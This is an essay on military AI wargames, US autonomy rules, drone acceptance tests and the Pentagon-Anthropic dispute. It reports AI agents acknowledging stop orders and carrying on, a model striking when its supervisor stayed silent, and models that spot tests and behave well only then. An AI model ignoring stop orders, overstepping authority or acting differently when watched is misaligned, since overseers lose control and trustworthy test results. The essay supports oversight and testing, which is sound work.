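Goldblum and Reddie object that a game played once shows one possible future, which may not be the most likely. Without a comparison, nobody can tell what caused the outcome. They helped build SIGNAL, a nuclear wargame in which researchers can add or remove a weapon by changing the cards the players hold. Repeated play gave some support to the theory that low-yield nuclear weapons make nuclear use more likely. The approach dates back to at least 1990, when *Superpower Crises in a Less Confrontational World* (Niblack and Kanter) described games whose designers could change a key variable and run the crisis again.

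Comparing groups requires everything else to stay the same. RAND made small changes to the Robot Insurgency script between runs to sharpen the discussion. That is sensible when the aim is to collect ideas, but it means a difference between two groups might come from the script.

Repetition also can't correct a bias that every run shares. League and Dawson, writing in War on the Rocks about language models as players, compare this repetition to weighing a steak a hundred times with the butcher's thumb on the scale. With human players too, if a briefing exaggerates how fast rogue agents spread, a hundred groups will all respond to the exaggeration.

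### When players learn the cause

Robot Insurgency hid the culprit until the second turn, which steered its players towards attribution. In the European exercises, the scenario named both the model and the criminals misusing it, and the players argued about thresholds, the developer and their allies. The scenarios also differ in other ways, so hiding the culprit may not fully explain the contrast.

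Because RAND hid the cause from the players, the exercise can't show whether attribution matters more than, say, backup power. The players' request for better attribution may still be sound, since real attackers do hide. Hiding the cause also took up half of a two-hour session. If RAND had revealed it at the start, the players would have had more time to plan against rogue agents, but they would have skipped the stage at which a government might attack the wrong country. RAND could measure the effect by telling half of the groups the cause at the start and comparing their requests with those of the other groups.

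### Assumptions that come back as findings

The most serious objection to using exercises as evidence is that the results may repeat what the designers put in. Wolfe's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) describes a November 2025 game in which ChatGPT played Russia against 15 NATO defence attachés and other senior military representatives. In the scenario, a Russian drilling platform had anchored in Norway's economic zone near Svalbard. Over five turns, the AI kept up the pressure without starting open conflict, which Wolfe counts as a success.

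But the AI's instructions included a penalty for escalation, based on the risks of NATO retaliation, Chinese disapproval and instability at home. Wolfe acknowledges that this penalty encouraged caution. Russia experts found the AI too measured, partly because it never made a nuclear threat. The models escalated in Payne's games, where the scoring favoured escalation.

Some of what happened near Svalbard is better evidence. The AI invented a legal justification for the Russian presence, and the attachés had to debate how to challenge a baseless but plausible-sounding claim. The escalation penalty doesn't explain that debate, and real officers supplied the attachés' side of it.

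The choice of players and subjects can also bias the results. *Human vs. Machine* acknowledges that its players lean towards a US perspective. Longview Philanthropy, which funds work on AI risk, helped pay for both the nuclear workshop and RAND's centre for exercises like Robot Insurgency. RAND says its donors have no influence over its findings. Still, people who worry about AI disasters are more likely to fund exercises about them, so the number of such exercises doesn't show how likely the disasters are.

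Games also encourage people to act, a bias that League and Dawson say runs contrary to reality. Someone who has given up an afternoon to respond to a crisis will be reluctant to recommend waiting. The players also know that nobody will die. Tecott thinks it is a leap to infer from even a realistic game how a leader would act when facing the destruction of cities.

Outsiders can check for these problems only if they can see the script. Schneider told the Hoover Institution that academic researchers generally publish their designs and data, while the Defense Department generally doesn't.

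### What exercises are good at finding

Defenders of these exercises reply that critics judge them by the wrong standard. Goldblum and Reddie distinguish games for teaching, for exploring a problem and for testing a hypothesis, and say that people often confuse the last two. Smith and colleagues classify their exercise as exploratory and argue that gaming helps when nobody yet knows which factors matter or how they relate.

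The design of an exercise matters less when people can check its findings elsewhere. If players complain that the government has no list of connected robots, an official can call the relevant departments the next morning. Once the departments confirm that there is no list, it no longer matters who the players were or how far-fetched the scenario was. A result such as "advisers would confront China" can't be checked this way, so its credibility still depends on the players and the scenario.

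Exploration still needs more than a few runs. If one group in five would notice a particular gap, four runs would miss it about 41% of the time (0.8⁴), and the designers would need 14 runs for a 95% chance of finding it. If half of all groups would notice the gap, four runs would have a 94% chance of finding it. Participants in only one of the four Robot Insurgency runs worried that the agent had compromised ordinary communications, so three runs could easily have missed this concern.

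Agreement between different games is more convincing than repeated runs of the same game. US games about Vietnam in the 1960s gave remarkably consistent results even though the players, situations and designs changed, according to an article in War on the Rocks. A 1962 game led to the conclusion that American troops, once sent, would "be there for some time". But this example is famous because the warning came true, and people rarely write about games whose warnings did not come true.

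Another defence is that players learn from taking part. Wong and Heath found little research confirming that wargames improve thinking. A reply in War on the Rocks cites plenty of research on learning by experience and argues that a good facilitator could use even Monopoly to teach people about business, by discussing what the game gets wrong. Such learning may justify holding an exercise, but it does not justify citing the outcome as evidence.

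Lin-Greenberg and co-authors are also cautious, recommending wargames more for explaining outcomes than for predicting them. Tecott thinks they underrate the method, because anyone who learns what causes a behaviour should also get better at predicting it. She is right about randomised games. The Stanford results support the modest prediction that the American response to a misfire will depend partly on what China does next, but a game played only once could not support such a prediction.

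### A better exercise: the patrol drone

Suppose a navy already uses an unarmed version of the patrol drone and wants to know how its staff would handle a breach. Before the exercise, it writes a one-page list of what the drone may do, who can change that and what the drone must do if it gets no reply. For example, the drone may follow foreign vessels but may not come within 500 metres of them. Unlike in the Stanford game, anyone can then check for a breach by comparing the drone's track with the list.

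Each team includes the people who would deal with the problem in practice: an operator, a watch officer, a legal adviser and an engineer from the supplier. Tarraf and colleagues found that discussions between operators and engineers in RAND's tactical game changed how the players used the robots and showed what commanders would need to understand about the robots.

All 40 teams receive the same complaint from a foreign coastguard, which says the drone came within 200 metres of its ship and threatens to shoot the drone down next time. A random draw has already decided for which 20 teams the complaint is true. Their drone's records show that it broke the limit. The other 20 teams are the control group, and their drone's records show that it stayed 600 metres away. The teams see the records only if they ask for them.

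The teams write their own orders, and rules fixed in advance determine what happens next. For instance, a team that leaves the drone flying might receive a second complaint. Afterwards, judges who don't know which group a team was in record whether the team checked the drone's track, how long that took, whether it grounded the drone and what it told the coastguard.

A control group of players who faced no breach would show how often people blame a system that kept to its limits. None of the human exercises in the table has such a group, so none can show this. If a navy grounds a drone after every complaint, even when the drone kept to its limits, opponents can easily stop its surveillance by complaining.

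Before the first run, the designers, the navy and the supplier each record what they expect. With 20 teams in each group, the exercise, like the Stanford game, would miss moderate differences between groups. But it could still refute a confident prediction. Suppose the supplier predicts that 90% of teams will find a real breach within an hour, and only 12 of 20 do. If the supplier were right, 12 or fewer teams would succeed in only about one in 2,400 exercises.

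## How exercises have influenced military policy, and what the rules now require

Armed forces reconsider their rules without waiting for exercises that have control groups. On 27 April 2026 the US Army brought 14 technology executives to the Pentagon for a half-day exercise on cyber defence. Two days later, the general in charge of the Army's cyber forces told reporters that his staff had to work out how much risk to accept from AI agents.

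### A cyber war too fast for people

The Army called the event AI Table Top Exercise 2.0. Breaking Defense's *Army plans fast follow-up to AI cyber wargame with industry* describes a scenario set in 2027, when a crisis in the Indo-Pacific has turned into a cyber war against US military networks. The enemy's AI attacks repeatedly and adapts to the Army's defences, arguably faster than human defenders can respond. Each executive suggested how to respond and then officers and officials asked questions, but nobody played out the attacks move by move.

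Brandon Pugh, the Army secretary's principal adviser on cyber matters, said afterwards that AI already helps to detect intrusions and that the Army now wants agents that can also act to stop them. He asked whether the degree of human involvement should vary with the situation, since the Army might accept more risk in war than in peacetime. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, the head of Army Cyber Command, said he had told his team to work out a "risk acceptance continuum", a scale of how far to let agents act by themselves as the threat grows. The Army also hoped to try out promising tools within 30 to 90 days, according to its press release *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense*, carried by EIN Presswire.

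A sliding scale can make sense, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose an agent can cut a suspicious server off from the network at once, or wait ten minutes while a person checks. If the attack is real, waiting allows 10 points of damage. If the alarm is false, cutting off the server does 2 points of damage, which the person would have prevented. In peacetime, when perhaps one alarm in 20 is real, waiting leads to an average of 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 points of damage per alarm, and acting at once leads to 0.95 × 2 = 1.9, so the agent should wait. In a cyber war where half the alarms are real, waiting leads to an average of 5 points and acting at once leads to 1, so the agent should act. Acting at once does less damage on average when more than one alarm in six is real.

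But the right setting also depends on what the agent is about to do. If the server runs a ship's air defences and cutting it off by mistake loses 50 points, the agent should wait unless more than five in six alarms are real. A single wartime setting for all actions would therefore be a mistake. Also, if that setting loosened the Army's controls under heavy attack, an enemy could attack heavily to trigger it and then trick the agents into disconnecting the Army's own systems.

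The exercise couldn't show where on the scale the Army should be. Its designers assumed that people would be too slow. They also asked executives which existing AI tools would help, although several of the executives' companies sell such tools and the Army planned to acquire some. In the published outline of the scenario, the danger comes from the enemy's AI, and none of the Army's agents makes a mistake.

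In RAND's Robot Insurgency, by contrast, nobody controlled the attacking agents, and the players asked for ways to shut machines down. Both groups responded sensibly to the danger they faced. Officers losing to a faster enemy will want to give their machines more authority, while advisers facing runaway agents will want to give machines less.

The Army could learn more from an exercise that combines an attack with a failure by one of its own AI agents. In half of the groups, an agent would wrongly disconnect a supply system during the attack. Comparing the groups would show how much freedom people still want to give agents after watching one fail.

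### The targeting doctrine of April 2026

In the same month, the Pentagon revised its doctrine on how US forces choose targets but did not announce the change. Bloomberg News obtained the document and described it in a story carried by NDTV. A new chapter on the future of targeting describes a future move from systems in which a human initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which would put the human on the loop instead of in it. It also says that the speed of future warfare and rivals' progress in AI may require "completely autonomous systems".

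A Joint Staff spokesperson told Bloomberg that the revision took several years and drew on lessons from many sources, including exercises and wargames. That is weaker evidence of influence than Eubank's account of what he learned in April, because the spokesperson didn't name an exercise or connect one to the chapter on AI. Exercises could as easily have prompted the revision's greater attention to civilian harm as its warnings about AI. The doctrine tells forces not to rely too much on AI output without human oversight. It also calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines on decisions made with AI, but doesn't provide any.

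The chapter describes a possible future and doesn't authorise any weapon. A Pentagon official said that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. Still, doctrine affects what officers train for and what they ask companies to build. Outside experts can't easily check the reasoning behind this doctrine because the latest public version dates from 2018.

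### What the Pentagon's directive requires

Doctrine guides how forces fight, but a weapon that chooses its own targets must also satisfy the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023). The Pentagon first issued this directive in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" but doesn't define "appropriate" or require a human in the loop. Horowitz (2025), a former Pentagon official, complained in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that people inside and outside the department often wrongly cite such a requirement.

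Much of the directive is meant to prevent "unintended engagements". The Department of Defense defines these as the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target, including unacceptable collateral damage. Its definition of failure covers human error, jamming and problems in how crew and machine interact, as well as faulty code. The goal is to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, because any weapon that can fire carries some risk.

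Testers must try each weapon in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts, and look for behaviour that nobody designed or expected. They must also show that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it misbehaves. Operators need displays they can understand and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Once the weapon is in service, the part of the military that owns it must watch for changes in the system or its surroundings that call for new tests.

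Three senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development begins, and three must approve them again before fielding. The policy chief and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The head of research joins them for the first and the head of acquisition for the second. Among other things, they check that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive these reviews if there is an urgent military need.

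A weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings or targets change so much that the earlier approval no longer covers it. This rule could be hard to apply to a weapon built on a language model, because developers now replace their models every few months and reviewers would have to decide whether each new version counts as a substantial change. Even versions with nearly the same name can behave very differently. For example, Mythos 5.1 did far better than Mythos 5 in the UK institute's simulated challenges.

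### Weapons that skip the senior review

One exemption covers weapons that defend crewed ships or staffed bases against attacks that are very fast or come in large numbers, if an operator supervises the weapon. This is reasonable because a crew under heavy missile attack may not have time to approve each shot. But the exemption would probably also cover a battery used the way Patriot was in 2003, when it shot down friendly aircraft in some of the best-documented breaches by any automated weapon.

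It is less clear whether the AI weapon in the Stanford game would need senior review. It might be exempt as a defence against incoming missiles, but the exemption applies only to "materiel targets", meaning equipment, so a weapon that fires at boats full of militia seems to fall outside it.

Another exemption depends on how the military intends to use a weapon. A drone that could find and attack targets by itself needs no senior review if the military intends to use it only against targets that an operator has selected. Commanders need specific approval to use it more freely later, but the drone itself may have no lock that enforces this limit.

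Exempt weapons must still go through testing, and officials must record why they consider a weapon exempt. The directive does not cover some technology, including cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms and systems that are not weapons. The agents the Army discussed with the technology executives would defend computer networks, so none of these tests or reviews would apply to them, even though the exercise was about giving them more authority.

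### The June 2026 memorandum and the overdue update

President Donald Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* on 5 June 2026. It orders national security agencies to adopt AI faster, bars suppliers from disabling or changing a system without government approval, and requires AI systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. Several of its definitions are relevant to systems that exceed their authority.

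The memorandum defines the chain of command as "the properly designated succession of individuals" through which authority, direction and control pass. An AI system is not an individual, so it can't be part of the chain. If a commander gives an agent a task and the agent passes part of it to a second agent, neither agent acquires authority of its own, and the commander remains answerable for both.

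Controllability means being able to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". Including outcomes is wise, because a system can acknowledge an order and then mostly fail to follow it, as the drone does in Sahoo's scenario. But the definition sets no time limit, so a navy that discovers a wrongful shot in the records and corrects the software a week later has arguably met it.

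The definition of "AI incident response" covers only degraded performance and lost or leaked data, whether from malfunctions or attacks. It doesn't obviously cover an agent that performs well while doing something nobody authorised. The term "control incident", which US cyber agencies defined in October, describes that case much better because it depends on whether anyone instructed the agent's actions.

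The memorandum also gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September 2026, to update Directive 3000.09 so that AI systems "respect the chain of command and operational authorities", and ordered a review of the directive every year after that. In early December there was no public sign of a new version, though the Pentagon may have finished it quietly, as it did with the targeting doctrine. Until a new text appears, the 2023 directive is the best public guide to the rules.

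Work on the weapons themselves has firmer dates. Under an internal memo of 30 November, officials must choose the new command's first permanent commander by 7 January 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The command should reach its first level of readiness by 1 October 2027.

### British, NATO and UN rules

America's allies use similar phrases, several of which appear in The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site. Britain's JSP 936, the defence ministry's rules on AI, calls for "appropriate human oversight", and related British policy refers to "meaningful human control" through involvement suited to the context. NATO's principles for AI in defence, adopted in 2021 and revised in July 2024, require "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and clear human responsibility.

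All of these phrases leave commanders and officials to decide how much human involvement a situation calls for. The more important difference is that the American directive governs weapons, while JSP 936 and the NATO principles apply to defence AI in general, including software that only gives advice. But a principle as broad as "judgment and care" doesn't specify what a duty officer should check before acting on an AI system's report.

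International law won't settle the matter soon. On 21 November 2026, the 128 countries in the UN convention on certain conventional weapons agreed to "elaborate" an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons by 2028. According to Banner and Backbone's *No Binding Killer-Robot Rules Before 2028. The U.S. Wanted Slower Talks*, some countries had rejected the word "negotiate", and the result may not be legally binding. Nearly 100 countries had wanted binding rules quickly. Vesti.bg's *САЩ ще блокират глобалната забрана на роботите убийци* reported that the United States had proposed five more years of work towards a non-binding instrument, arguing that governments can adopt and update such rules faster as technology changes. Every member state must consent to the outcome, so any one can block it.

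### Speed, accountability and weaker safeguards

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has argued that military procedures are too slow. "The pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it," he said when he announced the Autonomous Warfare Command, The Straits Times reported in *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. On this view, a review that delays a useful weapon also does harm, because soldiers must fight without it in the meantime.

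Supporters also say that faster adoption does not mean less responsibility. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presents the memorandum as preserving clear accountability under the chain of command. In *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* (Nguyen and Horowitz), Horowitz finds more continuity than change, and says that experts from both parties have argued for years that humans must remain responsible. In *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, Klare (2026) even sees a turn towards caution, partly because the memorandum requires rigorous testing.

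Critics doubt that these words will restrain anyone. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), from the privacy group EPIC, says the memorandum pays only "lip service" to constitutional rights. The memorandum replaced one from the Biden administration and reversed several of that administration's oversight requirements, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). Horowitz himself asks whether anyone trusts this White House to carry out a policy of responsible AI. Even before the memorandum, Human Rights Watch (2023) called the 2023 directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks of autonomous weapons.

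A week after Trump signed the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat and Marine Corps veteran, wrote to Hegseth about the 90-day deadline. Gallego (2026) warned that a hasty update could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. He also warned that an enemy might trick a poorly tested American weapon into hitting civilians in an allied country, so that the ally closes its bases to US forces. Neither the Stanford game nor RAND's exercises included an enemy trying to make an American weapon misfire. A future exercise should include one, because ordinary accuracy tests may miss a fault that appears only when someone tries to cause it.

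The memorandum's text doesn't remove the directive's tests or senior reviews, which remain in force until the Pentagon changes them. The critics have a stronger case when they question whether the department has the time and people to apply its safeguards. In October 2026 GAO, the government's audit office, published a survey of ten officials, each working on a different Pentagon AI project. Four said their project's requirements weren't aligned with the department's principles for responsible AI, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system once it was in use.

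Ten officials are too few to represent more than 300 projects, and some of the ten projects were at an early stage. The staffing figures are stronger evidence. The office that helps teach these principles had permission to hire ten people in 2023, but by February 2026 it had filled only three of the posts and was unlikely to fill more. An updated directive could keep every safeguard and still fail because there are too few people to carry it out.

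Accountability also has limits. Determining who answers for a breach gives commanders a strong reason to be careful, but it doesn't give them more time or better information. Greater accountability would not have helped the crew that shot down the British Tornado in 2003 recognize it as an aircraft, because they had about a minute to decide and their screen wrongly labeled it a missile.

### Which rule covers which breach

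The American rules cover some kinds of breach far better than others.

| Kind of breach | Main rule | What the rule leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Refused order | Operators must be able to switch functions off (directive), and systems must be controllable (NSPM-11) | How fast the system must obey, and what it should do if nobody answers a request |
| Wrong target | Testing and senior review to prevent unintended engagements (directive) | Many defences of ships and bases skip senior review |
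| Unintended effect | Weapons must finish engagements within the time and area commanders intend (directive) | Whether two forces' permitted moves could together cause an escalation |
| Loss of control | Protection against tampering and intruders (directive) | Cyber agents fall outside the directive |
| Mistaken reliance | A warning against over-reliance, and commanders' responsibility for targeting (doctrine) | No required test or review for AI that only gives advice |

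The directive partly covers cases where an operator doesn't respond, since it requires a weapon that goes beyond its intended time or area to break off the engagement or get an operator's input. But it has no general rule that an unanswered request counts as a refusal. GPT-4o's behaviour when its supervisor stayed silent is a good reason to include one in the next version.

Unintended effects are harder to regulate because each step leading to them may be permitted. In RAND's deterrence game, the allies meant to sink the Chinese submarine, so the sinking was not an unintended engagement under the directive, although nobody intended the missile battle that followed. A drone that alarms a foreign captain by following his ship hasn't used force. Senior reviewers could ask how an opponent might interpret a new weapon's ordinary behaviour, and could reasonably use a wargame to find out. RAND recommended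 similar checks after its game.

### AI that advises but does not fire

The directive covers advisory software that points out or ranks possible targets for an operator when that software is part of a weapon system, so it would apply to the software that produces the label on a Patriot crew's screen. A chatbot used by an intelligence analyst would fall outside the directive, even if its answer leads to an attack. This is the most serious gap, because the false report that reportedly sent US forces towards a Chinese ship came from such a tool.

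Gallego asked about friendly fire caused by such software's recommendations, as well as by autonomous weapons. At a hearing in Washington in September, critics also warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can verify it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). CSIS's proposal to treat targeting software as a weapon system would bring more of it under the directive. But the proposal might not cover a general-purpose chatbot, which may be used both to summarise a ship's cargo manifest and to draft a travel request. Sending every such tool through two rounds of senior review would also be impractical.

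The Pentagon's rule for its programmers may be a better model. Since 8 September 2026, they have had to treat AI-written code as unverified input, and a person must review and approve any AI-generated change to functions that matter for safety or security. Developers remain fully accountable for the code and must record which models they used, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*.

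Analysts could use the same approach in intelligence reports. They would mark each claim that came from an AI system as unverified, and the mark would stay with the claim when someone copied it into another report or used software to summarise it. Before commanders used force based on a marked claim, a named person would have to confirm it from a source the AI had not produced. In the ship case, the commanders planning the boarding would have seen that the claim about nuclear components came from a chatbot and that nobody had confirmed it.

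Such checks take time, and officers facing a fast-moving attack would be tempted to skip them. Limiting the rule to claims that could lead to the use of force would reduce the burden. Exercises could help set the details. For example, organizers could give half of the teams a marked report and the other half an unmarked one, then count how many teams in each group ask for confirmation before they act.

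## Turning exercise findings into contract terms and acceptance tests

A rule about AI weapons affects a particular drone only when a buyer writes it into the purchase contract. The buyer has to turn a concern from an exercise into a requirement an inspector can check, then refuse delivery until the drone passes. If the navy now wants an armed version of its patrol drone, for example, the drone must stop when told to and stay within its limits when it loses its radio link.

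### From a finding to a clause

Both requirements are based on earlier findings. One drone in Sahoo's scenario acknowledged an order and then mostly ignored it, and in Xu and colleagues' simulations GPT-4o sometimes launched a strike when its supervisor didn't reply. Neither finding shows how often a real drone would fail, but the navy doesn't need to know that to demand a working stop command.

The figures in this table are invented.

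| Step | Stop when told | Stay within limits without a link |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | An agent can acknowledge an order and carry on | An agent may act when nobody answers its request |
| Requirement | Within 5 seconds of receiving "stop", the drone locks its missile and turns away | After 10 seconds without a signal, the drone treats open requests as refused, locks its missile and flies a set route home |
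| Evidence | The test range's instruments, not the drone's own reports, record the lock and the track | The same, while testers jam the link at moments the supplier can't predict |
| Contract clause | The navy takes delivery only after an agreed number of trials without a breach | The same, and a change to the software requires a new test |
| Duty after fielding | The crew sends a practice stop order on every patrol, and the supplier must explain any failure | The navy checks the drone's track after every lost link |

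A drone could pass both tests and still break its limits. Suppose it must stay at least 500 metres from foreign ships, and it is 1,000 metres from one and flying towards it at 40 metres per second. The link fails just before the operator orders it to stop. The drone flies on for 10 seconds before it reacts to the lost link and needs another 5 to turn, so it covers 600 metres and ends up 400 metres from the ship. The drone therefore has to enforce the distance limit on board, with or without a link, and the acceptance test should include this case. A shorter wait would also help, but then the drone might fly home whenever a headland briefly blocked its signal.

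### How much a clean record proves

Suppose the drone completes *n* independent trials without a breach. If its true breach rate is *p* per trial, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of happening:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

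| Trials without a breach | Breach rate could still be as high as | Expected breaches in 10,000 missions at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

Thirty drones that each fly one mission a day would complete 10,000 missions in about 11 months. Even after 3,000 trials without a breach, the navy can't rule out ten breaches in that time.

The test can also be unfair to a good supplier, because a drone with a true breach rate of 0.1% has a 26% chance of at least one breach in 300 trials. If the contract allows one breach, the navy needs about 475 trials for the same 1% bound. The contract shouldn't allow unlimited retakes. A drone with a 1% breach rate passes a 300-trial test only about 5% of the time, but a supplier who takes the test ten times with the same drone has a 40% chance of passing at least once.

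The bound applies only to missions like those in the trials. If an enemy jams one mission in ten but testers never jammed any, the trials provide no evidence of how the drone behaves under jamming. Repeating the same situations can also make the bound look lower than it is. If testers run 30 situations ten times each and the drone behaves much the same way each time a situation is repeated, they have closer to 30 independent trials than 300, and the bound is closer to 10% than 1%.

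The count of trials restarts whenever the drone's software changes, because the earlier trials tested different software. At ten test flights a day, 3,000 trials take 300 days, by which time the developer will probably have replaced a language model on board. A better design would put the stop command and the distance limit in a small, separate program that the model can't alter. The navy could test that program thoroughly once and keep the result when the model changes, as long as the program can overrule any model. Sahoo similarly demands that restrictions on an agent work from outside it, where the agent can't reason its way around them.

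The navy also has to know when the software has changed. The Pentagon's software instruction of September 2026 is a useful precedent because it requires programmers to record the AI models they use. According to Harper (2026), in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*, the record also covers versions and significant datasets, and goes into a package of evidence, much like the list of components that buyers already ask for. The instruction also requires Pentagon organisations to check an AI tool's performance benchmarks before deployment and to keep monitoring them in use. A drone contract could include the same duties and also require a record of the version of any model on board. After a breach, investigators could then tell whether the drone was running the version that passed the acceptance tests.

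The hardest problem is a model that recognises a test. Anthropic's newer models were much more likely than its older ones to suspect that their alignment was being tested. Suppose a model recognises 240 of 300 trials as tests and behaves perfectly in all 300. Only the other 60 show how it behaves when it thinks the mission is real, and the navy wouldn't know which 60 those were. The bound for real missions is therefore 3/60, or 5%.

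Sahoo's "control probes" may help. These are small, harmless corrections that the agent can't distinguish from routine orders during ordinary missions, such as an order to turn a secondary sensor slightly. They test the agent in the field, where it has less evidence that it is being tested. However, an agent that turns a sensor on request might still resist an order to abandon its target.

NSPM-11, a White House memorandum of June 2026, gave the Pentagon and the head of US intelligence 120 days to submit standard methods for testing national security AI. It allows publication only "where appropriate", so suppliers may see methods that outside researchers can't.

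### Who may switch the drone off

RAND's players wanted the government to arrange targeted shutdowns with manufacturers. NSPM-11 seems to take the opposite approach by requiring the government to make sure that no company can disable, degrade or materially modify a system that troops depend on "without Federal Government knowledge and approval".

A government-held stop control could meet both aims. The manufacturer would build the control into every drone and keep a list of which drones run which software, but only the navy would hold the codes to trigger the control. If the manufacturer found a dangerous fault, it would have to warn a named duty officer within an hour and identify the affected drones. The officer would then decide whether to stop them. The navy could use different codes for each drone, so a thief who stole one could not stop the whole fleet.

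This arrangement leaves the manufacturer powerless if the officer does nothing. The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands* points out that under the memorandum, a company can't withdraw a deployed model on its own, even if it has safety concerns about how the military uses it. But the memorandum's wording leaves room for approval in advance, so a contract could let the manufacturer pause drones of one faulty version for an hour if the duty officer doesn't answer. The navy would reasonably refuse this in wartime.

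A safety fix that changes the drone's behaviour is also a material modification and needs the navy's approval, so the contract should set a deadline for the navy's answer. It should also list the drone's automatic stops, such as stopping when it loses its link, as functions the navy has approved. Otherwise someone could argue that a drone that will not fire without permission lets its manufacturer "prevent use" of it.

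Codes held by the navy work only for software on the navy's machines. If a planning tool runs in a company's data centre, the company can always switch off the computers. To guard against this, the navy would need its own copy of the model or would have to rely on the contract's penalties.

OpenAI has supported a legal requirement for "effective shutdown controls", while Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, has called technical kill switches redundant, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A kill switch seems easier to justify for a weapon in flight than for a chatbot, which a user can stop by closing the window.

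### The dispute over Anthropic's limits

Nguyen and Horowitz distinguish who controls a deployed system from what it may lawfully do. The ban on disabling a system covers only control, whereas the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is mostly about use.

The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes how the dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic began. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of its Claude models. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to drop those too. Anthropic refused, and Hegseth declared it a supply chain risk, which shut it out of defence work.

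The Pentagon argues that elected leaders and commanders, not suppliers, must decide how to fight. It feared that people could die if a model refused instructions during an operation, according to the law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that a supplier which reserves control over lawful military uses creates uncertainty for the people running operations. This uncertainty is a real problem even if the supplier never objects, because commanders have to plan for the possibility that it will.

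Anthropic replied that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the harm a mistake could cause. It said it had never objected to particular military operations, and offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Its limits were purely contractual. The company could not see how the Pentagon used the model, and could not "access, alter, or shut down" it once it was in place.

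Two courts have reached opposite results under different laws. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the Pentagon had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, voted two to one to uphold a separate designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk, under a law that did not require bad intent. The majority observed that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked (Stanciuc, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, 2026). The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the model after delivery, but the majority thought it was enough that the company trained the model and could in theory supply updates (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026).

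The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, objected that this reading makes a contractor a risk merely for being willing and able to enforce its contract, according to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). CCIA represents technology companies, which have an interest in the question. Seventeen former national security officials also warned that the ruling will discourage suppliers from building in safeguards, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*.

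On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear its case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take it. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic was "definitely" still a risk because its terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). His complaint covers more than the two limits in the California court's account of the negotiations.

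NSPM-11 now directs agencies to end contracts with companies that show a repeated "pattern of conduct" inconsistent with its policies, as far as the law allows. Agencies can grant exceptions for up to a year. *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), from the law firm Crowell & Moring, interprets this as an order to drop AI companies that wish to limit how the government uses their products. The text is less clear, because it forbids companies the *capability* to prevent use, and a contract term may not give a supplier that capability if the supplier can't enforce it technically. Breaking Defense notes that the exceptions could allow the use of Anthropic's Mythos, which the National Security Agency was already using.

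Other suppliers have kept their own limits, including OpenAI's rule against directing autonomous weapons. According to *Google DeepMind Engineers Quit Over Military AI* (Dennis, 2026), Google's contract rules out autonomous weapons without "appropriate human oversight and control". Google's wording seems easier for the Pentagon to accept because commanders can argue about what "appropriate" means.

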